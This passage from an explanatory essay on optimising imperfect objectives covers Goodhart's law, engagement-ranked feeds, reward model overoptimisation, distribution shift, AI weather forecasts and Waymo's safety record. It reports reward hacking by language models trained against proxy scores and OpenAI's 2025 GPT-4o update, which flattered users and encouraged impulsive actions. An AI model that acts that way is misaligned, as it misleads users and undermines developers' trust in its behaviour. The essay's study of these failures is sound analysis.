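The objective improves at every step, so a company that tracks only A + B sees nothing wrong. True value also rises at first, because the feed started with very little revenue or good engagement, but then it falls. The loss in true value is largest relative to the gain in the objective at the last step. Reducing C and D from 1 to 0 each frees only two of the 100 units of resource, which raises the objective by 0.14 and lowers true value by nearly 1.9.

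Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation process settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

The result is not always a loss. A feed that started at (0, 0, 10, 0), with a true value of 10, would gain 4.1 from the same optimisation. The paper's stronger theorem shows that the loss can be unlimited under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of true value, however low, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that full optimisation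 ends at or below that level.

The feed example cannot produce an unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the theorem's conditions, but their model also requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources. The example measures resource use as a sum of squares, so lowering an attribute frees resources only while that attribute is above zero. If well-being fell to −3, its square would be 9, so it would use up resources instead of freeing them.

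The loss can grow under a different resource limit. Suppose true value is A + C, the objective is A alone, and A² + C can be at most 50. C has no minimum, and lowering it by one unit frees one unit of resource. With C at 1, A can reach 7, for a true value of 8. To raise A to 10, the system must lower C to −50, for a true value of −40. To raise A to 20, it must lower C to −350, for a true value of −330.

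Few real attributes can fall forever, but a fall to the lowest possible level can still do serious harm. For a delivery driver's safety, that level is a fatal accident. The assumption of a shared limit is more questionable, because a better map might make a round both shorter and safer. The theorems describe the end of the process, when the system has used up all such improvements, and they don't establish how close any real system is to that point.

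Later papers study objectives that leave nothing out but are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that should pass through a useful intermediate state to reach a goal that earns a large reward. The objective mistakenly gives a twentieth of that reward for being in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a long time before it can earn anything more, so it gets a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small an error is allowed in an objective, some objective within that limit is catastrophic. But the catastrophic objective in the proof is artificial, and the paper predicts that most natural objectives that meet a strict standard will be well aligned.

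### Protecting the values left out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can prevent the loss by stopping the system from changing any unmentioned attribute. Because those attributes then stay at their current levels, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in true value. But in the feed example, freezing them also prevents any gain, because C and D, fixed at 7, use 98 of the 100 units and leave just enough to keep A and B at 1. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to freeze.

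Another solution is to keep updating the objective. This doesn't help with a system so wasteful that it destroys a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The person should switch such a system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers an attribute left out of the objective only to raise those included. At each update, the person includes the attributes where an extra unit of resource currently adds the most value. Within some distance of the current state, any change that raises this objective also raises true value. True value is therefore guaranteed to improve if the person updates the objective again before the system can move beyond that distance.

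In the feed example, spending slightly more resource on an attribute at level s adds value at a rate of 1/(2s). At the start, this rate is 1/2 for A and B and 1/14 for C and D, so A + B is the right objective. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the rate is 1/10 for all four, so the person should stop the system. If they don't check until it reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), all the gains will have disappeared.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. Each objective includes only two attributes, the one where resources add the most value and the one where they add the least, and the system keeps the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the system can give up some C for more A and reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a true value of 18. It can then give up some D for more B and reach (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true value of 20, the highest the limit allows.

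All of this assumes that the person can tell how much each attribute currently matters, including those too hard to put in the objective, and can change the objective whenever necessary.

### Engagement ranking on social media

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell blame engagement metrics for contributing to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. Researchers have since tested parts of that claim on real feeds. Ranking by engagement does seem to increase engagement. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that experiments consistently find that people with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on a platform, and are more likely to keep using it in the long run, than people with chronological feeds.

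*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users want what they engage with. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

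The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread).

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Both sets of tweets reflect whom people chose to follow, so that choice alone doesn't explain the difference.

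But users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and those tweets also made them happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm had raised users' satisfaction a little in general and lowered it for politics, rather than driving it to its minimum as in the feed example. The study is also only a snapshot. Over time, engagement ranking may influence what people post and whom they follow, which would change the chronological feed too.

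Users' stated preferences are also a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets per person by stated preference, which reduced anger and partisanship. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers avoided this increase in one-sidedness by breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of less hostile ones. Even this version drew only on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

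*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an algorithm can learn from users and still go against their values. The researchers asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values in posts. Users' values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats but only −0.04 for Republicans, for whom it was slightly positive in a replication.

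Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. An angry reply still counts as engagement, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people.

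### Changing the feed in field trials

Randomised trials give better evidence about what a ranking does to people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The trial found no effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties, which is evidence against the more alarming versions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim.

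Whether a conservative shift is good or bad depends on one's politics, but a measure of engagement doesn't register it either way. The shift may also be hard to reverse, because turning the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people went on following such accounts after switching it off. A platform that updates its objective late may therefore not undo what the old one did. (People who had chosen the chronological feed may also simply react differently from those who hadn't.)

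Users' own tastes matter too. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports on an Indian video platform whose algorithm maximised the time people spent on it. In an experiment with 8 million users, some saw random posts instead of the algorithm's choices. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because those most interested in such posts used the platform less. When they did find toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

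*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest trial of alternative feeds. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added reliable news, one showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and one favoured political posts likely to interest supporters of both parties.

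On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so chance could fairly easily produce one result this strong. An earlier ten-day trial on X, which they cite, found a similar effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

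If the existing rankings had already maximised the time people spent on each platform, any change to them should have reduced it. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may be able to benefit society without losing business. In the model's terms, X may still have had room to improve some things without giving up others. However, the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

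Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the alternatives, especially those that added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that such posts can be unpleasant to read, or may have displaced posts that people valued. An objective designed to protect one neglected value can evidently harm another, but this doesn't always happen. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 Bluesky users, in which a feed that limited the influence of extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts while people continued to enjoy the platform.

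Adding a safeguard without changing what the system learns from can also backfire. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The campaign's content was popular, and the recommender learned from the new data and changed what it showed people. The increase lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

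## Why stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure can make results worse

An objective can include everything people care about and still measure it with error. A delivery firm might, for example, score each possible route by estimating its value to the firm, the driver and the customer, with estimates that are right on average but wrong in individual cases. The route with the highest score then tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Whether a longer search still leads to a better route depends on what the errors are like.

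### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option that looks best is usually good, but its estimated value tends to be too high.

Suppose the true values of possible routes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the planner's estimate of each route adds an independent error with the same distribution. Variances add, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate among 100 routes averages about 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and that route's true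 value averages about 1.8.

The planner gets only half the estimated value, but 1.8 is still much better than the 0 expected from a random route. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the optimiser has made an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. Commenters on the post compare this with the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

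The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a choice between three options in their correction to the original paper. If all three are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If each option is one unit better than the next, the excess is 0.54, and if the gaps are three units, it is only 0.07.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. When the average true value is 0 and everything is normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

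estimate × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

In the routing example, this halves every estimate, so the planner's forecast becomes correct on average, but the same route still ranks first. The adjustment can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. A route with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 1 drops to 1.5, while one with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 drops only to 1.6, so the planner should pick the second.

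### When a longer search leads to a worse choice

So far, comparing more routes has always helped. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can change if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls as x grows, but more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

Suppose one route in 1,000 has a mapping glitch that adds an enormous amount to its estimate, whatever its true value. The glitches also vary so much in size that the route with the biggest one always ranks first. The table shows what happens as the planner compares more routes.

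| Routes compared | Winner's expected estimate, without glitches | Winner's expected true value, without glitches | Winner's expected true value, with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When some routes have glitches, the planner should stop after comparing 100 to 200. If it compares 10,000, the one it picks almost certainly has a glitch, so it does no better than picking at random.

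Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, demanding ever higher scores eventually selects options that are no better than average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are independent but have sufficiently light tails, true value keeps rising as long as better options exist. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tails of the error determine which form applies.

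Developers of language models often try to prevent such problems by penalising a model for drifting too far from its starting point during training. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in ten million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million points. A new model that gives this answer once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 100 points with almost no drift.

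Light-tailed errors can also make results worse if they depend on true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true value again has a standard deviation of 1. Estimates are exact for options more than one unit from the average, but have errors with a standard deviation of 2 for options closer to it. An option with an estimate above 6 is over a million times more likely to be one near the average with a large positive error than one whose true value is that high. Raising the minimum acceptable estimate from 1.5 to 3 lowers the average true value of the accepted options from about 0.70 to 0.34.

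Errors can also grow as a search moves away from familiar options. A planner that learns travel times from past rounds has good estimates for the usual roads. If it searches millions of routes, it will find some through alleys that no van has used, where its estimates are little more than guesses. It will then favour the alleys whose travel times it underestimates.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

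In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, an optimiser selects for noise as well as the goal, as in the optimiser's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because a Bayesian adjustment can allow for the noise. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the adjustment corrects the forecast but can't recover the value lost to poor information. The mapping glitches are also regressional, because they are unrelated to a route's true value, although their effect is much worse.

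In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as with the unused alleys. The model may be too simple to fit these situations, or the world may work differently there. For example, wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. This form is harder to anticipate because a measure can work well until optimisation reaches such situations.

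Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to indicate. A teacher who alters students' grades does not improve their learning. Similarly, a delivery firm could reduce complaints by hiding the complaints form.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Several forms of Goodhart can occur together. Breeding cobras is also a causal failure because it increases the number of dead snakes without making anyone safer.

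### Measuring the effect in reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Asking people to judge the results at every level of optimisation would have been very expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

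The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used these choices to train and check smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score in two ways and checked the gold model's score of the same answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, much as the planner picks a route. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so it gives high-scoring answers more often.

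With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation counteracts this. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 150 candidate answers and disappears at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

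Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the gold score fall, so another form of Goodhart's law must be involved. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra words stopped being useful. Kwa and colleagues later examined two public reward models and found that the scores probably had light tails. They therefore suspect that Gao and colleagues' result comes from errors that depend on true value, though they could not check every possible answer for extreme scores.

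Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not produce better answers for a given amount of drift.

The gold model is also a stand-in for people. The experiment measured how much the proxies' errors relative to the gold model grew under optimisation, but it did not test whether people's choices between answers reflect what they really want.

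### What later experiments have added

The same pattern keeps appearing in the training methods developers have adopted since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall when an AI judge scored answers against a written list of criteria. The researchers trained a model on medical questions using a weaker judge's scores, and regularly had a stronger judge score the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about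 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

Stronger optimisation does not always lower the true score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, the true score in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n increases. Depending on the proxy's errors, it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which an inaccurate proxy does no harm because it overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

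A reward model's errors matter most among the answers it scores highest, because optimisation selects those answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) identifies these errors as the main cause of overoptimisation. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for a strong optimiser.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more data helps, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a simple formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

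√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If drift is not the limiting factor, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Allowing more drift than the data can support brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxies, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which is close to the routing example without glitches.

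The remedies tested so far help only partly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduces overoptimisation, but the improvement levels off after about three rounds. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at each training step so the model could not rely on any single shortcut, such as opening every answer with a summary that makes it look well organised. When they left out about half, the stronger judge's score on science questions still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

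### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

People's choices between answers can be biased, which Gao and colleagues' experiment did not account for. For example, people may prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn this preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training then makes a language model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The effect depends on whether agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers.

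Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and optimising for a slightly biased reward doubles the odds of agreement. The rate rises to 18%. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, doubling the optimisation pressure squares this effect, so the odds become four times the original and the rate rises to 31%. Doubling the pressure again raises it to 64%, although the bias in the reward has not changed.

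In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

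OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis, but OpenAI reported no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

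OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

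The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

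The testers' unease was justified in this case but vague, and OpenAI did not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Meehl asked for this kind of record from clinicians who overruled a formula. Without one, it is hard to know how much weight the testers' doubts should carry against a good test result.

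## New situations, and people who respond to the system

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and no set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. In an open environment, past data can stop being a reliable guide because something new happens or because people change their behaviour in response to the system.

### Small and large worlds

Much of modern decision theory goes back to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's theory, before choosing an action, a person works out what each available action would lead to in every possible state of the world. Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and warned that nobody could follow it completely, even to plan a picnic. He meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified situations in which a person can list everything that matters. In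 a large world, people have to leave some problems until they come up.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer builds on this distinction in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022). He argues that complex models trained on a lot of data do best in stable, well-defined worlds, and that simple rules can beat them in unstable ones. A complex model fits many details of the past, some of which stop holding when the world changes. A simple rule ignores most of those details, so such changes are less likely to make it wrong.

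From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated American flu levels from people's searches. It had been trained on winter epidemics and underestimated swine flu, which arrived in spring 2009. Google then made the model more complex, and it later overestimated flu for long periods. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that simply repeating the latest official figure gave smaller errors. Simple rules also depend on something staying the same. This one works because flu levels rarely change much in a week or two, and it would be useless for predicting next winter's peak.

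### A limit on error in new conditions

A difference between the cases a system learned from and those it now meets is called a distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a yes-or-no rule can do after one. Suppose a delivery firm has a program that predicts whether customers will be home, and takes it to a new city. If h is the rule the program learned in the old city, then, ignoring sampling error,

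e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + d/2 + λ

Here e is the share of cases that a rule gets wrong. The term d/2 measures how different the new cases look. Two rules the program could have learned may disagree more often in one city than in the other, and d/2 is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest error, summed over the two cities, that any single one of these rules can achieve.

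The proof compares h with h\*, the rule with the lowest total error. In the new city, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. They disagree there at most d/2 more often than in the old city, and in the old city they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose h is wrong for 10% of customers in the old city, d/2 is 20 percentage points, and h\* is wrong for 4% of customers in the old city and 6% in the new one. Then h's error in the new city is at most 10 + 20 + 4 + 6 = 40%. The actual error may be much lower, but a guaranteed maximum of 40% is hardly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

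The firm can estimate d before making any deliveries, by training a program to tell the two cities' customer records apart, but it cannot estimate λ without outcomes from the new city. A shift can also greatly increase errors while leaving d at zero. If a lockdown raises the share of customers at home from 20% to 90%, the addresses and parcels look the same as before, but a rule that always predicts "out" goes from being wrong 20% of the time to 90%.

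Training on some outcomes from the new city helps. If the firm gives them half the weight, the shift can add at most half as much to the difference between the error the firm minimises and the error it cares about. In this example, that bound falls from 30 points to 15. But a program that relies heavily on a few new cases will also learn patterns that occur in them by chance. And for a situation that has not happened yet, there are no new cases, so nobody can calculate the bound in advance.

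### Weather beyond the local record

Record-breaking weather is a good test of how data-driven models handle new situations, because it goes beyond a place's past data and forecasters can soon check their forecasts against what happened. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three leading AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), later published in a journal as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They counted a record whenever the weather at a point on the map went beyond anything in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records,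 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate than all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

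Scoring forecasts only when a record occurs never penalises false alarms, so a model that forecast a heatwave every day would do well. Zhang and colleagues also ran checks that counted false alarms, and HRES still came out ahead. But Zhang's later paper with Biegert and colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), found that the ranking depends on which score is used. The table uses that paper's results for 2022 to show how each model did for every 100 heat records that occurred.

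| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES did best on a score that ignores false alarms, but at longer forecast lengths it did worst on a score that can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained fairly similar amounts of information. A service that warns frail people about heat would probably accept more false alarms to avoid misses, but one that closes schools might not.

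AI models of this type can also miss records for a reason that has little to do with novelty. Developers train them to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of what might happen. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C, the best forecast by that measure is 37°C. If the record is 38°C, the model forecasts no new record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, which may well be 40°C.

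Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided this problem by comparing systems that each produce at least 50 possible futures. At three days ahead, the two AI systems' Brier scores for record heat in 2022 were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based system's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every future the physics-based system produced, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts reduced these misses to the AI systems' level, but the corrected forecasts still had worse Brier scores than the AI systems.

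Here too, the results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. They were mixed when Wessel and colleagues used a different reconstruction of the year's weather, but the AI systems led again when the team used readings from 5,778 weather stations. The study covered only heat in a single year, so it doesn't show how the systems would do on storms or wind. Still, Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, and for heat they seem to have been wrong.

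Weather that breaks a local record is also not always new to a model. A temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Madrid. According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

These results only partly fit Gigerenzer's claim. HRES did well on records in the first study, but it is an enormous program, not a simple rule. It benefits because the same physics applies on ordinary and record-breaking days, which gives it a rule that works on both. A low λ means having such a rule. None of these studies tested human forecasters.

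### Waymo's crash record

City streets are an open environment where people and machines do the same job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
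| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

For its own cars, Waymo's comparison uses the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and the miles people drive in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the data include both vehicles' miles.

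An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for them. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

Critics want more independent evaluation of Waymo's cars, according to Quartz, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. They say that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped, that the worst crashes are rare, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. Waymo does publish the data needed to repeat its calculations, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods.

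Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is a small count, but even if Waymo was lucky and would typically have had nine, the reduction would still be about 84%. There is much less evidence on deaths alone.

The choice of human drivers is a more serious limit. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. This makes it a sensible test of whether Waymo makes a city's roads safer as they are now, but it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo also cannot adjust the comparison for the time of day, and its cities get little snow.

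A crash in January 2026 shows why it matters which human driver a driverless car is compared with. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the same position and speed, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in such places.

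### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for confirmation to a person in a remote office. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

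This can happen suddenly. Suppose, for example, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At five requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 30 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the last faces a wait of 15 minutes. Each dark signal is a familiar problem, and Waymo said its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time many more signals were dark at once.

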